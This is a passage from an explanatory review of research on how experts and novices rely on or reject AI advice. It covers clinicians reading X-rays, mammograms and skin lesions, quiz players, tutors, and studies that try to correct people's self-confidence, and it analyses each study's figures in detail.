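Experts may also worry about blame. An adviser who misdiagnoses a leaf can explain their reasoning to the farmer, but may find it harder to defend having followed a computer. There is little direct evidence for this. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla varied the type of business decision, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm, and how accurate the source was. A high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on algorithms less than it increased reliance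 on people, particularly for reporting decisions. Accountability could explain this if people expect more scrutiny of what a company reports than of how it operates. But the study did not vary expertise.

Experts who fear blame would probably be wary of AI advice on the kinds of case where they have been taught the AI fails, since ignoring an explicit warning is hard to excuse. On other cases, their response would depend on whether the training protects them from blame. If their employer accepts "the AI is reliable on this kind of case" as a defence, they would probably reject less advice on those cases. If they are blamed regardless, learning about the AI's errors might only make it seem riskier, and they would reject more advice on all cases.

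Finally, checking advice takes effort, and an expert who is about as accurate as the AI gains little from it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, people who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as the session went on, even though all of it was appropriate. The paper attributes this to the accumulated effort of reconciling each recommendation with their own view.

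If experts discount AI advice because using it takes effort, onboarding should suit them well, provided the rule it teaches about the AI's errors is simple enough to save them work. They should then reject less advice outside the failure region and keep using the AI for longer.

### When experts are right to reject advice

Someone who knows the subject can sometimes see that the AI is wrong, although all four explanations treat discounting as a mistake. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes how experts recognize familiar situations and quickly pick out the relevant details. Experienced firefighters, for instance, think about what caused a fire and what may happen next, while novices pay more attention to its color and heat. Experience produces this skill only if the task is predictable and people get quick, accurate feedback. A farm adviser who never finds out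 whether a diagnosis was right may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Skilled perception can also conflict with instructions about what to look for. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from lists of the visible features, or from both. Reading the list before looking at the photograph made residents more accurate but family doctors and dermatologists less accurate. The list, which mixed relevant and irrelevant features, apparently interfered with their practised way of looking. A rule that makes experts check each case for particular features could conceivably interfere in the same way.

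Experts can also form a lasting bad impression of an AI because they notice its errors. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had people review the output of an image classifier. Its overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some participants saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Experts who saw errors early trusted the classifier less for the rest of the session, while those who saw it succeed first adjusted their trust as they watched it perform. Novices relied on it too much because they could not recognize its errors.

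The result for experts is about trust and may not apply to reliance. If it does, the order of examples in onboarding matters, because onboarding deliberately shows people an AI's errors before they start work. Experts might learn more if onboarding began with cases the AI gets right.

To separate justified rejection from blanket discounting, researchers can compare how often people reject the AI inside and outside its failure region. Take the 100 leaf photographs again, with the classifier wrong on 15 of the 30 blurred ones and 5 of the 70 sharp ones. Three invented advisers might reject these numbers of labels:

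| | Sharp photographs (70) | Blurred photographs (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the error boundary | 5 (7%) | 15 (50%) |
| Rejects one label in five, whatever the photograph | 14 (20%) | 6 (20%) |
| Never looks at the labels | 14 (20%) | 15 (50%) |

The adviser who acts on the boundary and the one who rejects a fifth of all labels both reject 20 in total, so a study that reported only overall rejection would show no difference between them. The gap between the columns distinguishes them, because it is 43 percentage points for the first adviser and zero for the second.

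But the adviser who never looks at the labels also shows a difference of 30 points. This adviser is right on 85 percent of photographs and may know nothing about the boundary. Their answers differ from the classifier's more often on blurred photographs only because the classifier makes more errors there.

Asking advisers for their own answer before they see the classifier's solves this problem. When the two answers differ, advisers who ignore the classifier always keep their own, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. Advisers who act on the boundary usually keep their own answer on blurred photographs and switch to the classifier's on sharp ones. An untrained comparison group is still needed to show that the training caused this pattern, because experts may work out the boundary for themselves.

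Rejections within the failure region also show whether people use anything besides the rule. Half of the classifier's labels on blurred photographs are wrong, so an adviser who rejected 15 of these labels at random would catch seven or eight errors. Catching 12 would suggest that the adviser can also recognize a bad diagnosis.

### Experienced tutors and novices

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online panel. All participants first took a short lesson on effective praise, which acknowledges something specific the student did and credits effort more than ability. They then judged whether tutors' comments to students were effective praise, 20 on their own and 80 with labels from GPT-4. Some labels came with a written explanation, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right on 16 of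 every 20, but did not teach anyone where it went wrong.

Averaging the four conditions with AI gives these results:

| | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 30% | 20% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 18% | 11% |

Tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong labels than novices did, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones from a general readiness to reject. It measures that ability with d′, the difference between the two rejection rates after each is converted to a standard normal score. Someone who rejects right and wrong labels equally often has a d′ of zero. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 0.4 for both tutors and novices, so the tutors were more ready to reject the AI's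 labels but no better at telling which were wrong.

Even so, the tutors accepted 70 percent of the AI's wrong labels. They made the same mistake as the AI on only 52 percent of such cases when they worked without it, so its labels misled them too. The AI's first five suggestions were always right, so a bad first impression is unlikely to explain why the tutors were more reluctant to follow it.

It is also doubtful that the tutors were experts at this task. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better than the novices, whereas Larrick and Feiler's definition of expertise requires superior performance. The tutors may have seen themselves as experts without having the skill. The study also doesn't show that AI helped the novices more than the tutors. The novices' accuracy rose by 4 points and the tutors' by 2, but the difference between these gains was not statistically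 significant.

The written explanations partly test the idea that experts discount AI advice because they can't see the reasons behind it. When tutors saw only the AI's label, they rejected 21 percent of its correct answers. When they also saw a written explanation, they rejected 16 percent and no longer differed significantly from novices. But the share of wrong labels they accepted rose from 66 to 75 percent. Seeing the AI's reasons made tutors more willing to follow it whether or not it was right. When the explanation also included highlighting, the difference between tutors and novices was significant again.

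Teaching the tutors where the AI tended to err might not have helped. In each set of 20 cases, three of the AI's four errors were effective praise that it labelled ineffective. A sensible rule would be to accept the label "effective" and judge the nine cases labelled "ineffective" for oneself. The AI was right on six of those nine. If the tutors' error rates without AI were the same for both labels, they would also have got about six right, so they would have been about as accurate applying the rule perfectly as accepting every AI label.

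### Expert quiz players

Participants in another experiment had more obvious expertise. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. In the bonus rounds, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw answers from two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

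The teams' first answers were right 43 percent of the time and their final answers 82 percent of the time. An AI picked at random was right 59 percent of the time. When a team was wrong at first and at least one AI was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 3.9 percent of cases. When a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7 percent of cases. The paper's case counts for the last two rates add up to more than the 1,440 decisions it reports, so these percentages may be slightly off.

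Underreliance was therefore more common than overreliance, but the experts took up correct suggestions 96 percent of the time, so they did not generally discount AI advice. The study had no novice group, so it can't show whether expertise made underreliance more likely. Most rejections of correct advice came from teams that were sure of a wrong answer. These teams rejected correct advice 16.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for teams that were unsure. Teams did worst when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They failed to switch in 64.5 percent of these cases, although there were only 31 of them.

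The quiz players may have used advice better than the tutors because a quiz answer is easier to check. A player who can't recall a name may recognize it when someone suggests it, and can compare it with the clues. A judgement about praise can't be recognized as correct in this way. When the AIs disagreed, players revising an answer mostly used their own knowledge to choose between the options, and were right about nine times in ten. When they went by the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only about half the time. Explanations that cited specific clues made teams 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer, which fits the idea that people discount advice when they can't see the reasons for it.

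Other questions in the tournament tested whether players knew an AI's weak areas. On these, an AI could answer without asking its teammates, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI, but they had to decide before hearing the question. They muted AIs up to 30 percent more on subjects where the systems did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them unmuted on literature and military history. People who act on an AI's error boundary should show this selective pattern, though these players had found the boundary by watching the AIs compete, not through training.

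Muting helped eight of the nine teams. The exception was a strong team that muted too much and lost points its AIs would have won. Compared with the best possible timing, these experts muted too late in 73 percent of decisions, which kept an unreliable AI in play, and too early in 18 percent, by almost ten questions on average. Gor and colleagues suspect that teams gave up on an AI too soon because of its early mistakes, which resembles the effect of first impressions that Nourani, King and Ragan found.

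## Whether experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice

The tutors' expertise was doubtful, and nobody compared the quiz players with novices. Medical studies offer better tests because they have given the same cases to specialists and to colleagues with less training. If experts are sceptical and novices deferential, specialists should reject more of an AI's advice than those colleagues do, whether it is right or wrong. Almost all of these experiments gave clinicians advice without teaching them where the AI tends to fail.

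### Chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. These physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

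| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 90% | 75% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 50% | 38% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

The accuracy figures follow from the last two rows and from the gap between right and wrong advice that the paper reports. The radiologists' expertise made them better at judging advice rather than more inclined to dismiss it. They rejected more of the wrong advice than the other physicians did, but less of the right advice (10 percent, compared with 25). On d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, the radiologists scored about 1.3 and the other physicians about 0.4. The tutors and novices in the praise experiment both scored 0.4.

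Even so, they accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. They probably misdiagnosed more than half of these cases, because the researchers counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead. But nobody diagnosed the patients without advice, and some physicians would have made the same mistakes alone. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays with problems behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things anyway.

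Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, and these physicians did not rate it as worse when they thought it came from an AI.

Gaube and colleagues called physicians "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong diagnoses in the 2021 experiment. None of the characteristics they measured, including years of practice, predicted who was susceptible among either the radiologists or the other physicians. But two cases per person are too few to identify gullible individuals. If every radiologist had a 50 percent chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both by luck and a quarter would reject both. The actual shares were 28 percent each.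 If the other physicians all had the same chance as each other, 39 percent would accept both and 14 percent would reject both, close to the actual 42 and 17. The experiment shows a difference between the two groups, but little evidence of lasting differences between individuals within each group.

### A smaller fall or a higher start

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 participants sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

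| Experience | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI was right. The very experienced readers did much better than the rest when it was wrong, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. This group contained only five people, with more than 15 years of experience on average. Moderately experienced readers were just 5 percentage points more accurate than beginners when the AI was wrong, though beginners were significantly more biased than both other groups when it suggested too high a category.

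*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the experiment also encouraged readers to trust the AI, which is the opposite of teaching them when it is likely to be wrong.

The very experienced readers may have resisted wrong advice better, or they may have been better at reading those 12 mammograms anyway. Finding out which is true would require comparing readings of the same mammograms with and without AI, but every reader had the AI's suggestion for every mammogram.

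In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. They read the scans once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless piece of blood vessel as an aneurysm. Without the AI, the inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these places as certainly harmless, and with it only 23 percent. The moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 percent. The very experienced ones, all certified neuroradiologists, stayed at 63 percent.

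Experience did seem to protect readers from the AI's errors in this experiment. Experienced and inexperienced readers started at the same level, but only the inexperienced readers' scores fell a lot. The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI's correct marks, finding 69 percent of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. Each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could change any of these results.

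Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. Fear of blame may therefore push some experts towards the AI's answer.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI's errors drew attention to something an expert could inspect and dismiss. Findings that the AI misses may be harder to catch. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use their skill at recognizing tumors.

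A larger experiment gives a less favorable view of experience. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care physicians in Sweden. Participants first diagnosed all the photographs alone, then diagnosed them again in a new order with suggestions from an invented AI, which was wrong on three.

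| Clinical experience | AI right (18 images): alone, then with AI | AI wrong (3 images): alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (73) | 69%, 83% | 35%, 17% |
| Up to 5 years (78) | 64%, 81% | 40%, 24% |
| 6 to 10 years (74) | 67%, 83% | 42%, 27% |
| 11 years or more (34) | 71%, 87% | 56%, 36% |

The most experienced physicians were the most accurate on the three misleading images, but only because their accuracy was higher to begin with. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 18 for the students. In relative terms, however, the physicians' accuracy fell by about a third and the students' by half. Hedman and colleagues concluded that less experienced participants were misled more often, but this depends on whether the drop is measured in relative terms or in percentage points, and it is based on only three images.

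Kim and colleagues' very experienced readers specialized in the kind of scan they were reading. Hedman and colleagues' most experienced physicians had spent at least 11 years in general clinical work, but working alone they diagnosed only 69 percent of the eardrums correctly. Family doctors probably seldom get the feedback they would need to improve at diagnosing eardrums with experience.

### Specialists who reject too much

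Dermatologists come closer to the stereotype of the sceptical expert. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's answer. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, but switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

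As a result, the AI raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 1 percentage point. Accepting every suggestion would have raised it by about 15 points, calculated from the same counts. The dermatologists avoided most of the harm from wrong advice by ignoring nearly all advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 10 percent of the time if it was right and 14 percent of the time if it was wrong, so they were not choosing well between good and bad suggestions. On a broader measure, however, the paper reports that they relied slightly more on correct advice than on wrong advice. It also reports that more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

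Ear specialists showed a milder version of this pattern in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026). When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors accepted the AI's answer 66 percent of the time, senior residents 84 percent and junior residents 80 percent. When they rejected it, professors reached a correct diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in only 8 of 48. The professors thus rejected the AI's answer more often than the senior residents did, but without better judgment.

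Gaube and colleagues' radiologists were much more willing to follow advice than the dermatologists, probably in part because they saw it together with the X-ray, while the dermatologists had already committed to an answer. The kind of task and profession may matter too. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the correct ones.

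### Who gains from AI among radiologists

If inexperienced clinicians gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, it is unclear who benefits overall. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. They gave each estimate on a scale from 0 to 100, sometimes with an AI's estimate in front of them and sometimes without. The researchers took the average estimate of five chest specialists as the truth, and calculated how much each radiologist gained:

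gain = average error without AI − average error with AI

After a correction for measurement noise, individual radiologists' gains from using the AI ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points. Those in the upper half gained 0.47 points on average, and those in the lower half lost 0.36. The researchers could not predict which radiologists the AI would help. They looked at whether radiologists had more than six years of experience, specialized in chest images or had used AI tools before. When they combined all three to predict who would gain more, the two resulting groups gained almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.09 points, though the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest difference.

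Radiologists' accuracy without AI did not reliably predict their gain either. Measuring both on the same cases can easily make them look related, because the gain is calculated from the error without AI. A radiologist who has an unlucky run on the cases they read alone will have both a high error and a high gain. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measurements, each extra point of error without AI appeared to add about 0.3 points to the gain. When they measured accuracy on one set of cases and the gain on others, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

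Other research does suggest that beginners gain more. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a systematic review, found 13 studies with usable results for individual readers, and in several of them less experienced readers benefited more. But many of the experience groups in these studies had just one reader.

The quality of the AI's advice mattered far more than any characteristic of the radiologists that Yu and colleagues measured. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 17 points. The radiologists' onboarding gave them general information about the AI's performance and practice cases that showed its predictions, but didn't teach them which kinds of X-ray the AI got wrong.

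Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because two people can gain about the same amount from an AI on average even if its wrong advice harms one of them much more. Suppose an AI is right on 90 percent of cases. A beginner's accuracy rises by 10 points when the AI is right and falls by 50 when it is wrong, while an expert's rises by 5 and falls by 10. Overall, the beginner gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points and the expert gains 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. Experience would barely predict how much someone gains from this AI, even though its errors harm the beginner five times as much as the expert.

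The range of experience in the sample also matters. Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, whereas Kim and colleagues compared residents in their first year of neuroradiology with certified specialists. Experience may protect people mostly through the skills they learn in specialist training, with each further year adding little. In their 2023 study, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists had about twice other physicians' odds of a correct diagnosis, but that years of practice did not predict accuracy. The results of the wound-photograph study by Kücking and colleagues were consistent with this. A hospital might expect a new resident to be more vulnerable to an AI's errors than a certified specialist, but it would have much less reason to expect a specialist with 15 years' experience to be safer than one with seven.

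### Physicians with training in AI

Knowing more about AI might help clinicians resist wrong advice, whatever their medical experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

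Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored each answer on its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants with unchanged recommendations averaged 85 percent and those with flawed ones 73 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The share who put the right diagnosis first was 90.5 percent in the first group and 76 percent in the second. These figures include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

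The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by an AI's errors after training, but it can't show whether training helps, because it had no untrained group. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registration by Akhtar and colleagues (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, describes the same three topics and doesn't mention particular kinds of case on which ChatGPT tends to fail. Knowing about such cases might not have helped anyway, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves.

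These physicians therefore had a reason to check everything, but no guidance on where to check most carefully in the roughly 12 minutes they had for each case. It is still unknown whether experienced doctors who were taught which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong would use that knowledge better than beginners.

Clinicians sometimes follow wrong AI advice even when they have spotted the right answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents assessed breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model, then chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. In 19 percent of the cases where they had chosen the correct category, they changed the plan to follow the AI's wrong estimate.

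## How self-confidence decides who defers to AI

The residents who chose the right BI-RADS category and then followed the AI's wrong estimate may have doubted their own reading. Anyone who disagrees with an AI has to compare their own chance of being right on the case with the AI's. From a lesson about the error boundary, people learn only the AI's chance, so they still have to rely on self-confidence to judge their own. Some of the experiments on this comparison tried to correct people's self-confidence, and others offered advice and measured who took it, but none taught people which kinds of case an AI gets wrong.

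### Right about the AI, wrong about oneself

Call the AI's accuracy on a certain kind of case a, the person's own accuracy p, and the accuracy they believe they have q. The better choice depends on whether p is greater than a, but people can only go by q:

answer for yourself if q > a, and otherwise use the AI's answer

Suppose the novice and the expert from the earlier worked example learned during onboarding exactly how accurate the AI is in each region. Each case has several possible answers, as when a farm adviser names a leaf disease.

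| | AI's accuracy (a) | Own accuracy (p) | Believed accuracy (q) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, failure region | 40% | 60% | 35% | Defers to the AI |
| Expert, reliable region | 95% | 85% | 97% | Refuses the AI's answer |

In every 100 such cases, the novice gives up 20 right answers and the expert gives up 10. If a fifth of all cases are in the failure region, as before, these losses cancel the whole benefit of the rule they were taught, even though both know the error boundary perfectly.

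People who misjudge their own accuracy make a different decision only if the AI's accuracy lies between their actual accuracy and what they believe it to be. A novice who was right 60 percent of the time but believed 45 would still correctly reject the AI's answers in the failure region, because the AI's accuracy there is below both figures. When the decision does change, the loss is the difference between the person's actual accuracy and the AI's, which can't be larger than the person's error about themselves. An expert who is right 94 percent of the time but believes 96 will wrongly reject an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, but will get only one more answer in 100 wrong as a result.

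People's reactions to a stated accuracy partly fit this comparison. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 121 online participants read excerpts about companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and a stated accuracy for it, which was randomly either 51 or 80 percent. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer this often:

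| | Stated accuracy 51% | Stated accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence decisions | 16% | 30% |
| Low-confidence decisions | 40% | 45% |

The AI's stated accuracy significantly affected only high-confidence decisions, though this alone doesn't show that its effect on low-confidence decisions was different. With two possible answers, someone who is completely unsure has a 50 percent chance of being right, so even the weaker AI is slightly better and the AI's exact accuracy shouldn't matter much. Someone who believes they are right 70 percent of the time should reject the weaker AI and accept the stronger one. But even unsure participants rejected the stronger AI more than half the time, so many of them either didn't believe its stated accuracy or didn't act on it.

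### Operators of a simulated plant

In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray linked operators' use of automatic controls to the difference between their trust in the controls and their confidence in running the process by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) had described four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, in which operators could run three controls automatically or by hand. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controls.

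The operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes towards automation. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could therefore behave differently, and a lesson that corrected their ratings of both would not remove that difference.

Operators could also be slow to give up manual control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances impaired their manual control. The rest continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults disabled the automatic controls, but they had little choice.

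### The level of confidence and its accuracy

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the example, it is 25 points for the novice, who has low confidence, and 12 points for the expert, who has high confidence. Neither level of confidence is wrong in itself. The novice would be well calibrated if they were right 35 percent of the time.

For a series of predictions, researchers often use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into M bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right:

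ECE = sum over all bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose an adviser makes 20 diagnoses. On ten of them, average confidence is 90 percent and seven are right, a gap of 20 points. On the other ten, average confidence is 60 percent and six are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is half of 20 plus half of zero, or 10 points. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so an ECE of 10 points could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

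A low ECE doesn't guarantee good decisions about individual cases. An adviser who is right on 75 percent of leaves and reports 75 percent confidence in every diagnosis has an ECE of zero, but they can't use that confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

The measure is also unreliable for a person who has made few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated person makes four predictions in each of five bins between 50 and 100 percent confidence, chance alone will give them an ECE of about 16 points on average.

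### Ma and colleagues' attempt to correct self-confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested whether better-calibrated people rely on AI more sensibly. Their framework sorts people's first answers by whether they were right and whether the person was sure. In a task with two possible answers, a disagreement with the AI means that exactly one side is right. Someone who goes by their own confidence alone will then do the following:

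| First answer | Confidence | Response to the AI's disagreement | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Keeps it | Right |
| Right | Low | Switches | Wrong |
| Wrong | High | Keeps it | Wrong |
| Wrong | Low | Switches | Right |

The person's confidence matches their correctness in the top and bottom rows but is misleading in the middle two. The AI's confidence can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues expected the worst decisions when both are misleading, such as when a person doubts their correct answer and the AI gives a wrong one with high confidence.

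In the first experiment, 94 online participants read 20 profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each profile, they gave an answer and rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Some also saw the AI's confidence. The AI was right on nine of the ten cases where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low, so its confidence score was a rough guide to which cases it was more likely to get wrong.

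When people disagreed with the AI, they made more final errors if their own confidence was misleading, as the framework predicts. People with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) also had more underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34). These correlations are hard to interpret, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as underreliance if the AI was right and as overreliance if it was wrong. Someone who is bad at judging incomes will therefore score high on both, however much they trust the AI, and may well be overconfident too, which would raise their ECE.

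Showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change ECE or accuracy. It was associated with less overreliance and more underreliance, which suggests that participants may have become warier of the AI in general.

The second experiment left the AI out and compared three ways of calibrating 241 people:

- Before rating their confidence, some had to name features of the profile that favored the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
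- Others could bet up to 10 coins, worth 5 cents in total, on each prediction.
- A third group first made 20 extra predictions with feedback. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

People who considered the opposite, placed bets or received feedback were all more accurate than people who had no such help. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback lowered expected calibration error, but betting did not. Considering the opposite was more mentally demanding than the alternatives. People without help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two groups with improved calibration did. Asking users whether their confidence is about right is therefore a poor way to find out who needs help.

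In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the feedback session to 57 people and not to another 60. Both groups then worked with an AI that displayed its confidence.

| Measure | Group with feedback, compared with the other |
|---|---|
| ECE | Lower |
| Choosing the more confident side in a disagreement | More often |
| Accuracy before seeing advice | Higher |
| Final accuracy | Higher |
| Wrong final answers when the AI was right | Fewer |
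| Wrong final answers when the AI was wrong | No significant difference |
| Final accuracy when they had disagreed with the AI | No significant difference |
| Switching to the AI's answer in a disagreement | No significant difference |

The feedback group used the two confidence levels more logically but did not resolve disagreements any better. Its higher final accuracy probably came mostly from better first answers, which averaged 78 percent right, compared with 75 percent for the AI. The AI's advice did not significantly improve them. Better first answers would also mean fewer wrong final answers on cases the AI gets right, so underreliance could appear to fall even if people treated the advice the same way. The feedback session showed people the correct answers to extra cases, which may have taught them about incomes as well as about their own accuracy.

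Following the more confident side leads to errors when the AI's confidence is misleading. In the first experiment, the AI was unsure but right on six of the 20 cases and sure but wrong on one. In such cases, the feedback group in the third experiment made significantly more errors than the group without feedback, though it made fewer when the AI's confidence was a good guide. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may need to learn the AI's error boundary to deal with misleading confidence, which would combine onboarding with calibration, but they did not test this combination.

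### A tutorial for people who overestimate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju tried to correct people's view of their overall performance instead of their confidence in single answers. They were studying the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Their 249 online participants answered two sets of six logic questions. For each question, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

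On the first set, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32 percent of disagreements, compared with 53 percent for those who estimated their score correctly and 50 percent for those who underestimated it. The overestimators were also the least accurate, with 45 percent of answers right, compared with 61 percent for the correct estimators and 72 percent for the underestimators. The researchers concluded that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on the AI.

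The causation could also run the other way. The researchers identified overestimators partly from participants' actual scores, which already include the effect of the advice. Two people might both expect four right answers, but one rejects two correct suggestions and scores two, while the other accepts them and scores four. The first counts as an overestimator because they rejected the advice. Measuring self-assessment on separate questions would have avoided this problem, but the researchers did not do so.

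Between the two sets, about half of the participants had a tutorial of four questions. It showed them the right answers and explained any mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four, so people could see that it was fallible, but the tutorial did not describe the kinds of question on which it failed. People who had misjudged themselves on the first set then changed as follows:

| | Underestimators (37) | Overestimators (50) |
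|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Switched when wrong at first and the AI was right | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept their answer when right at first and the AI was wrong | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

This looks like a crossover interaction, in which the same tutorial helps people who overestimate themselves and harms people who underestimate themselves. The underestimators' decline was significant on all three measures, but the overestimators' improvement did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The researchers suggest that underestimators may have come to feel superior to the AI, or lost faith in it after seeing it make mistakes.

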